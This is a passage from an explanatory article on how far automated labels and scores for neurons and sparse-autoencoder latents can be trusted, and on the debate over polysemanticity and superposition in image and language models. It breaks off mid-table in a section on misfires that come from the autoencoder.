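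### High scores that failed stricter tests

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about simulation scores in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Bills and colleagues had labelled about 300,000 GPT-2 XL neurons, of which about 1,700 had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues picked 300 of these high-scoring neurons at random and tested their labels in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that each label covers and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on it. Second, they searched a large corpus for places where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 decided whether the label covered them.

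On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the words their labels covered (a sensitivity of 0.64), and the labels covered only 50 per cent of the firings (a precision of 0.50). Huang and colleagues instead call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", did not fire on "magenta" but fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

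The simulation score gave no hint of which labels would do better, although this is partly because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1. Huang and colleagues use an imaginary neuron to show how a bad label can score so well. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest firings and five chosen at random. The strongest firings are all on "2000", so the mistake comes to light only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If a share $q$ of all passages contains "2001", the probability of this is

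$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If $q$ is one in 1,000, the test would miss the mistake 99.5 per cent of the time, and the label could get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't fire for half of what the label covers.

These figures are for neurons and labels from 2023. Researchers have since turned mostly to SAE latents, which scored much better than neurons in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. Detection has also made it practical to test more passages per feature. But sampling is still a problem, because misfires outside the sample aren't counted.

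### Labels that change with the dataset

A label may also be accurate for one collection of text and useless for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took neurons from the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had labeled the neuron from the Quora questions alone would have counted its firing on the air battle sentence as a misfire.

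Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions in activation space, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

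Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences that are close together in that space tend to be alike. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction will often be close together, and so have something in common. Their shared pattern may therefore describe one part of the dataset rather than what the neuron responds to in general. The researchers advise testing every label on several datasets.

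More recent work shows that the choice of text still affects scores strongly. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 SAE latents from each of two language models while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

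The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a feature's score from run to run. A value of 1 means each feature's score is the same in every run, and a value near 0 means the scores are almost no help in telling features apart.

Detection scores were reliable when the researchers only reworded the labels, with reliability of 0.82 and 0.93 for the two models. When they instead drew a new random sample of activating passages from the same corpus, reliability fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and the reliability of simulation scores was slightly below zero. The top ten features by detection score in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Fuzzing scores were somewhat more reliable than detection scores across new samples, but they were unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

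The averages didn't show this instability. In one of the models, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. The ICC can also be low because the features barely differ in quality, but a ranking of them would still be mostly noise. Some differences between corpora are legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. However, van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two corpora of general web text. A single score from a small sample is therefore not a reliable test of whether a particular feature has a good label.

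### Testing for missed firings

Researchers often call an SAE latent interpretable when its activating passages have something obvious in common, but it may fire on only some of the texts that share this property. Tian and colleagues looked for missed firings without using labels, so that a poor label could not explain the misses. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity score is the share of these new texts that activate it.

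They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents for the model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but some that scored high on the usual tests did poorly. Of 1,347 latents with a detection-style score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

Human raters checked whether the generated texts were simply bad imitations. They compared one text at a time with a latent's activating passages, without knowing where the text came from. They called 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, compared with 83 per cent of real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 generated texts "unrelated".

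Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million latents, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of missed firings is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. The true averages may be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that fire rarely or need a long context. Their test can't detect misfires, since all the new texts are meant to activate the latent.

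In early trials, though, when the researchers added automatic labels to GPT-4.1-mini's instructions, the texts it wrote became less likely to activate the latents. Based on samples they read, the researchers concluded that some labels were too general.

### Near-misses and shared labels

Detection barely penalizes labels that are too general when the silent passages are chosen at random. Suppose a latent fires only on horses but has the label "animals". The judge accepts all 50 activating passages. If two of 50 random silent passages mention an animal, she wrongly accepts those, and the score is 0.98. If all the silent passages were about cows, dogs and sheep, she would wrongly accept all 50, and the score would be 0.5. Ma and colleagues described this bias in 2025 and proposed choosing silent passages close in meaning to the label.

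Researchers now regard tests on such near-misses, or hard negatives, as part of good evidence for a label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. Support is moderate if the label predicts correctly on unseen text, both activating and silent. For stronger support, the label must also survive hard negatives and deliberate searches for counterexamples, and it must distinguish the feature from similar ones.

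The last condition is hard to meet. Ronge and colleagues examined five latents from a single SAE whose labels all related to coffee. For each label, they chose a group of words that fit it, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for "references to cafes and coffee culture". They could not distinguish the five latents by their activations on these groups of words.

Human labels have the same problem. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analyses 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. They had given the most common label, "plural nouns", to 101 latents in 18 places in the models. In some of their notes they were more specific, recording for instance that a latent fired in scientific contexts or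 in several languages.

McCann uses information theory to measure how much a label narrows down which latent it describes. Identifying one of 722 latents takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven latents.

Several latents could deserve the same label, since a model may represent something like plural nouns in more than one layer. Many of the latents that the experts labelled also had related functions, which makes repeated labels more likely than in a random sample. A shared label becomes misleading if the latents fire on different texts, because each then misses cases that the label covers.

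To detect this, McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares a latent $f$ with another latent $g$ that often fires on the same texts. A judge sees $f$'s label and two texts, one on which only $f$ fires and one on which only $g$ fires, and decides which text fits the label better. The test repeats this for several choices of $g$ and many pairs of texts. A label that fits $f$ and $g$ equally well scores about 0.5, even if it did well in detection. McCann estimates that the procedure costs about 32 times as much as detection, and has not yet tried it on real labels.

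### Scores that need no label

Part of a score may come from how the test is built rather than from the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of a GPT-2 SAE. In passages where the latent fires, the software marks only tokens with an activation of at least 30 per cent of the passage's maximum. In passages where the latent does not fire, it sets the number of marks by counting all the active tokens in the firing passages, including weak ones. As a result, the non-firing passages have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in the firing passages.

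A simple rule that counts the marks, without using the label or the text, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had served as judges. The rule requires knowing how many marks appear in passages where the latent does not fire, but a second version that uses only the marks still scored 0.902 on 500 other latents, compared with 0.844 for the judges.

Simulation tests can have similar flaws. Neuronpedia's stored examples are 17 tokens long, and the software centres them on the strongest activation. A prediction that every feature fires only on the middle token had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

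The judges may not have taken the shortcuts. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of the one original judge still available for a retest barely changed. Chen also built simulation tests from passages cut at random positions. On these, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels carry information about when features fire. The results do not show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence by itself if counting marks would score 0.97, and Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best score that a rule can get without the label.

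### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another way to judge a score is to apply the same method where there is nothing to discover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should compare their findings with those from a network with random weights. In its example, a probe trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did better than chance on an untrained BERT.

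In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model had also found a clear difference.

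As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the numbers that represent each token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell to about chance, which suggests why random networks can score so well. Normally, a model turns each token into the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and random layers don't destroy this regularity. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on the word "horse", and the label "the word 'horse'" will correctly predict when it fires. Consistent with this, latents from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

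An untrained network can get a high average score, so a high average is not evidence that a network has learned something. But a high score on a random network does not show that the label is wrong. It also does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. The choice of random network also matters. For example, randomising everything except the token embeddings helps to establish whether the information was already there before the first layer.

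Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They scored 200 latents from each version by detection. A normal SAE averaged 0.90, and one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points averaged 0.88.

The second figure is less damaging than it sounds, because "close" allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, and the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, could learn freely. The version with a frozen encoder is a more demanding comparison, since each latent reads a random direction and training sets only its threshold and what it writes. About 30 per cent of these latents still scored above 0.7. Learned directions are clearly better on average, but as in BERT, some random ones seem meaningful too. So a few impressive examples from an SAE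 with tens of thousands of latents are weak evidence that it has found the model's own concepts.

### What a score leaves out

Better sampling, harder negatives and random baselines can fix many of these problems, but we can't use them to determine whether a misfire is a mistake by the model. As McCann points out, a detection score depends only on the label and on which passages activate the feature. A simulation score also depends on how strong the activations are, and a fuzzing score on where they occur. None of these tests includes information about what the activation represents inside the model.

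In the earlier example, widening the horse feature's label to "horse, or cow at night" raised its precision and sensitivity, and it would raise a detection score too. With a perfect judge and a random sample, the expected balanced accuracy would rise from about 0.87 to about 0.97. If the feature really stands for horses, a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring label will therefore choose the wrong one. Both labels would get the same scores if the feature instead stood for some property that horses and dimly lit cows share, but then the labeller would have made the mistake and the network would have made none.

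## Does firing on unrelated inputs show that a feature has several meanings?

A single property might explain why a feature fires on both horses and cows at night, since a cow at night looks something like a horse. Polysemantic features, by contrast, fire on inputs that seem to have nothing in common. For years most interpretability researchers thought polysemantic neurons were normal. In late 2026 several researchers challenged this view, partly by going back to the examples it was based on.

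### The cat and car neuron

The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Olah and colleagues described it in their 2020 paper *Zoom In*. Cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars all activate it strongly, according to AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons*.

Olah and colleagues relied largely on feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation, until the neuron responds very strongly to the image. For neuron 4e:55, the images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The researchers concluded that the neuron detected each of these separately, and not some subtle property that they share.

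The label "cat or car" is easier to accept than "horse, or cow at night" because the neuron repeatedly fires strongly on clearly visible cars, which is hard to explain as an error in detecting cats.

But if a neuron has two meanings, such as cat and car, its activation alone doesn't show which one is in the picture. Later layers can work this out by combining it with other neurons. Suppose a second neuron fires for cars and trees. If both neurons fire, there is a car. If only the first fires, there is a cat. On this view, someone who studies one neuron at a time misses the information carried by combinations of neurons.

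*Zoom In* also described a car detector with strong connections to many neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. The network appeared to be storing its car feature among the dog neurons, and the paper called this superposition.

The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each concept its own. For example, suppose a layer with two neurons represents horses by the direction (0.8, 0.6) and teapots by (−0.6, 0.8). The directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere with each other, but the second neuron responds to both. Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. AISafety.info cites work in which a network's random initial weights can leave a constant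 fraction of its neurons polysemantic, depending on the ratio of concepts to neurons.

### Superposition and interference

A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition uses this extra room, so the concepts' directions overlap somewhat.

Consider two neurons whose activations can be negative, and three concepts. Horses have the direction (1, 0), teapots (0, 1) and guitars (0.28, −0.96), all of length one. A later layer can read a concept the way a probe does, with a weighted sum that uses the concept's direction as the weights:

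| In the picture | Activation | Horse reading | Teapot reading | Guitar reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Teapot | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.96 |
| Guitar | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 | −0.96 | 1 |
| Teapot and guitar | (0.28, 0.04) | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The guitar produces a horse reading of 0.28 although there is no horse. This is interference. In general, if concept $i$ is present with strength $x_i$ and has direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the reading for concept $j$ is

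$$\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

The first term is the true strength of concept $j$, and the sum is the interference from all the other concepts.

The last row of the table shows why superposition suits concepts that rarely occur together. When a teapot and a guitar are both present, their contributions almost cancel, and the network can hardly detect either. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread showed with small networks that superposition can arise in training when the useful concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Sparsity also makes it possible to work out which few concepts produced a given activation.

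Real networks have far more dimensions, so the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. But interference adds up, so with 100 concepts present at strength 1, the total is typically about ten times as large, or 0.16.

The guitar's horse reading matters only if it affects later layers. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.5 from each reading and replaces negative results with zero. The guitar's reading of 0.28 becomes zero, so later layers don't treat the guitar as a horse. The reading is noise, and "horse" is still a good label for the direction. Now suppose the guitar is four times as strong. Its horse reading is 1.12, which passes the threshold, and later layers process the picture partly as a picture of a horse. That looks like a mistake by the model. Neither case gives us a reason to say that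 the direction means "horse or guitar".

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) apply a similar idea to the connections between features. Features that share the residual stream can be connected simply because their directions overlap. The researchers count a connection as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They train a one-layer language model and score each connection by the size of its effect on the output and whether that effect helps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic researchers had earlier seen many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

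A firing that makes the output worse (harmful interference) may be an error in the model's own processing, while one that changes nothing (irrelevant interference) is only a curiosity to someone explaining a misfire.

Superposition may also be confined to certain parts of a model. Much of the argument about language models concerns the neurons in their MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), blocks in which each neuron computes its own activation and then adds something to the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that well-trained models use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in these neurons. She argues that compression is more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause so much interference that the effort of correcting it would probably outweigh the benefit. She also points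 out that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. Most of her argument is about what would be efficient, and she presents it as her current belief. If she is right, something other than superposition must explain why an MLP neuron fires on unrelated inputs.

### The classic examples reconsidered

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks that its examples were errors. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

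Nick Cammarata now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes, according to a Chinese technology press report by 高允毅 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The pointed face of a fox, a flame, the front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat all activate it. Round things, such as balls and wheels, lower its activation.

On this account, the mistake came from feature visualisation, which searches for the image that activates a neuron most strongly and picks up irrelevant details. InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so the synthetic images contained whiskers and fur, and researchers took the neuron for an animal detector. Cammarata's newer version produces synthetic images that activate the network more as real pictures do. He also looks at what lowers a neuron's activation, which the original work largely left out.

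Cammarata also interprets the dog neurons differently, as responding to symmetrical objects that face the camera. On his account, the signal from a car's front passes through them to later neurons for cars and for dogs. He found nothing in the network that decodes a hidden car feature from the combination of dog neurons, and to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

If 4e:55 detects V shapes, its firing on cars counted as a misfire only because the label was wrong. But V shapes are easy to find in pictures, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' test with random directions showed that people are good at finding patterns. The flames and water jets are good evidence for the V label because they have nothing to do with cats or cars. The label should also explain the cat legs, and the neuron should respond less to cats' faces seen from angles that hide the V.

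Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will start to pack unrelated things together. Cammarata also tested this, by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. According to 高允毅, all ten neurons were easy to interpret, but each covered more than before. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. However, that layer largely detects curves and other simple shapes, which have obvious broader categories. The concepts in a late layer might be harder to group naturally, and a network with only ten neurons in a layer may not represent many of the concepts that the original network stored.

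The late layers of InceptionV1 had seemed the hardest to interpret. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, without changing the training data or model size. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

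### Offshoots and faulty tools

Neurons in language models had seemed even harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In 2023, Bills and colleagues counted about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models and a fundamental difficulty for interpreting them.

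Cammarata's estimates for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, are very different. They count "neuron poles". A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Counting poles separately removes some apparent polysemanticity, because a neuron could do one job when positive and another when negative without either pole counting as mixed.

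He explains the offshoots by a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows during training the way a branch sprouts smaller branches. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

The growth of the neuron explains why it fires on all these texts, but not what a firing means. Each step in the chain is small, but the two ends have little in common. A high activation from this neuron alone doesn't show a later layer whether the text contains "iy" or a phrase about home repairs, so the signal is as ambiguous as it was with cats and cars. The history still matters to researchers because, if neurons grow outward from a starting point, a neuron's other meanings should be near the one already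 known and easier to find. If networks instead pack concepts together arbitrarily, knowing one meaning is no help in finding the others.

Other firings seem unrelated only until the labelling tool improves. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In many of those places the next word was "boat", but the tool missed the connection because it had looked only at the text before each firing. Paulo and colleagues' feature for words about reputation was similar. Cammarata writes that the "unrelated jobs" his team examines in depth nearly always turn out to be problems of this kind.

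### Tests on a large language model

Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with more systematic measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to a few of them. A neuron in one of these MLPs computes

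$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

and adds $a\,\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream. Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the incoming activation, and $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ are lists of weights that belong to the neuron. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor decides whether $a$ is positive or negative.

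The researchers first tested how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the most strongly active neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the remaining 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

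The experiment removed all the weak activations together, so the small rise in average loss already includes their joint effect. But the effect could still be large on a few tokens. If the average loss were 2, a rise of 2.9 per cent would be 0.058 per token. Every token might have become slightly harder to predict, or the loss might have risen by 5.8 on one token in a hundred and stayed the same on the rest. The method also ranks neurons against each other on the same token, so it can keep an activation that is weak for that neuron, or drop one that is fairly strong.

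Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's meanings by tracing which earlier components drive each firing and which later components use it, then grouping firings with similar connections into "modes". Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really do have several meanings.

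They then tested whether short descriptions of the neurons could predict the neurons' behaviour. AI agents had written these descriptions after experimenting on the neurons. Given a description, a judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Using random text made the task easier, as in other detection tests.

In a second, more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a judge had estimated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. An ordinary simulation score counts every mismatch between real and estimated activations, while this test weights mismatches by how much they affect the model. However, it covers only strong firings. In a third test, texts written with the help of the descriptions activated neurons more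 strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

Earlier work had already suggested that neurons are reasonable units for explaining a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that control whether the model writes a singular or plural verb. They set every neuron outside the set to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

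$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the scores of the correct and the incorrect verb. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the chosen neurons working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 3.6 with only the chosen neurons working normally, and 0 with none working normally, faithfulness is 0.9.

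About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. SAE latents did no better. Neurons had seemed much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers measured the outputs of the MLPs, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. But a neuron can be useful in a circuit for verbs and still do something unrelated elsewhere, so we can't infer from this result how many meanings each neuron has.

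### A neuron that adds "John"

A neuron may fire on many kinds of input, but it always adds the same vector $\mathbf{w}$, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic used this fact to study polysemanticity through neurons' outputs. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

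One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for questions on two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and who wrote the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's. In both cases the neuron adds "John". Much past work used automated descriptions of when a neuron fires, and a description of that kind for this neuron doesn't mention the name.

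A researcher can misread even the neuron's output by forgetting the sign. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds the reverse of $\mathbf{w}$. Looking up the tokens that $\mathbf{w}$ promotes would therefore give the opposite of the neuron's effect.

Because of the architecture, every neuron writes along a single line, so doing so is not evidence that a neuron has a single meaning. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ could still be a mixture, such as the sum of a cat direction and a car direction. The neuron would then add both whenever it fired, and later layers would have to ignore one of them. Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that such mixtures are rare.

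The result leaves open a different kind of ambiguity, because "John" can refer to either the password cracker or the evangelist. A later layer whose computation depended on the difference would have to get that information from somewhere other than this feature. As with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' "war" feature, the firing on the password cracker is a misfire under an input label ("Gospel authors") but not under an output label ("the answer is John"). Here, though, the output label gives one simple description of firings that looked unrelated.

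Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen in this way generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Replies to the neuron studies

In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that how far these findings reach depends entirely on the texts Tigges and colleagues used. Researchers want to interpret models largely so that they can explain and anticipate strange behaviour, and models may show little of it on ordinary text. The writer suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, odd tokens known to make models behave erratically, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed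 to get around a model's safety training.

This objection is especially relevant to misfires, because a description can be accurate on nearly all ordinary text and fail on exactly the inputs that someone monitoring a model cares about. In earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the apparent meaning of neuron 221 changed with the collection of text used to examine it.

A second reply concerns the 92.2 per cent figure, which comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent.

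In all four families of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in the other families as well:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
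|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The figure for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact and kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule when the shared expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 per cent.

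The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, and those may already be alike. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from how the tokens are grouped. Goodfire's model may be different, because its router depends much less on what the token is.

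These counts don't show whether neurons have single meanings. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 can still fire on both cats and cars, and a model might use 286,000 neurons on a token because it has many separate things to represent. But the growing number makes it harder to fully explain what a model is doing, even if every neuron has a perfect label.

### What counts as one concept, and which firings count

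The two sides often agree about when a neuron fires but disagree about how to count its meanings. The "John" neuron has two meanings if they are counted by subject matter and one if they are counted by the neuron's output. The "iy" neuron has one meaning if a chain of small steps is enough to link its firings, and at least two if the firings must have something in common. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron seems polysemantic can depend on what a researcher regards as a single concept, so they group firings by what the neuron does. Cammarata, who doesn't think much depends on the answer, gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which one researcher might count as one thing and another as two.

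A neuron sometimes looks polysemantic because the researcher lacks the concept that connects its inputs. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a component that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix. These causes look unrelated to someone who has never heard of entropy.

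The example shows that a list of apparently unrelated inputs can't prove that a feature has several meanings. But this reasoning is easy to misuse, because nearly any collection of inputs has something in common if we search long enough. If we count every shared property or chain of associations as one concept, no firing can be a mistake. The horse feature would then stand for "large animals with a horse-like outline in the available light", and the cow at night would be a correct match.

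The numbers also depend on how weak an activation researchers are willing to count. Cammarata reports that a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and that the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including weak activations tends to add related topics to a neuron's description. Of the neurons Cammarata has examined more closely, about 97 per cent are not arbitrary mixtures if only strong activations count, although the samples are small.

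There is no standard definition of a "strong" firing. Suppose a neuron's activation can reach 10, but 90 per cent of its firings are below 1. Defining strong firings as the top tenth would include everything above 1, while defining them as those in the top half of the activation range would include only those above 5. Cammarata says his percentages depend on this choice and on what counts as one thing, and he advises against treating any single score as precise.

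The cow at night was a weak firing too, scoring 0.2 on the toy probe, compared with 1 for the horse. If values that low have no effect on later layers, the network doesn't process the cow as a horse, and the firing is neither a second meaning nor a mistake. The results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B make this a reasonable first guess about a typical weak firing of a neuron in that model. But they are averages over many tokens, which would barely change if a few weak firings had large effects. To learn whether a particular firing matters, a researcher would have to remove it and see whether the model's output changes.

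## When does a misfire come from the sparse autoencoder and not from the model?

An SAE latent is part of a separate network, not the model, so a latent labelled "horse" can fire on a cow even when the model has made no mistake.

### Misrepresentation and mismeasurement

In misrepresentation, the model is wrong. In mismeasurement, the tool is wrong: the latent's value differs from what the model represents and uses. For the cow at night, these possibilities combine in four ways:

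| | Horse latent silent | Horse latent fires |
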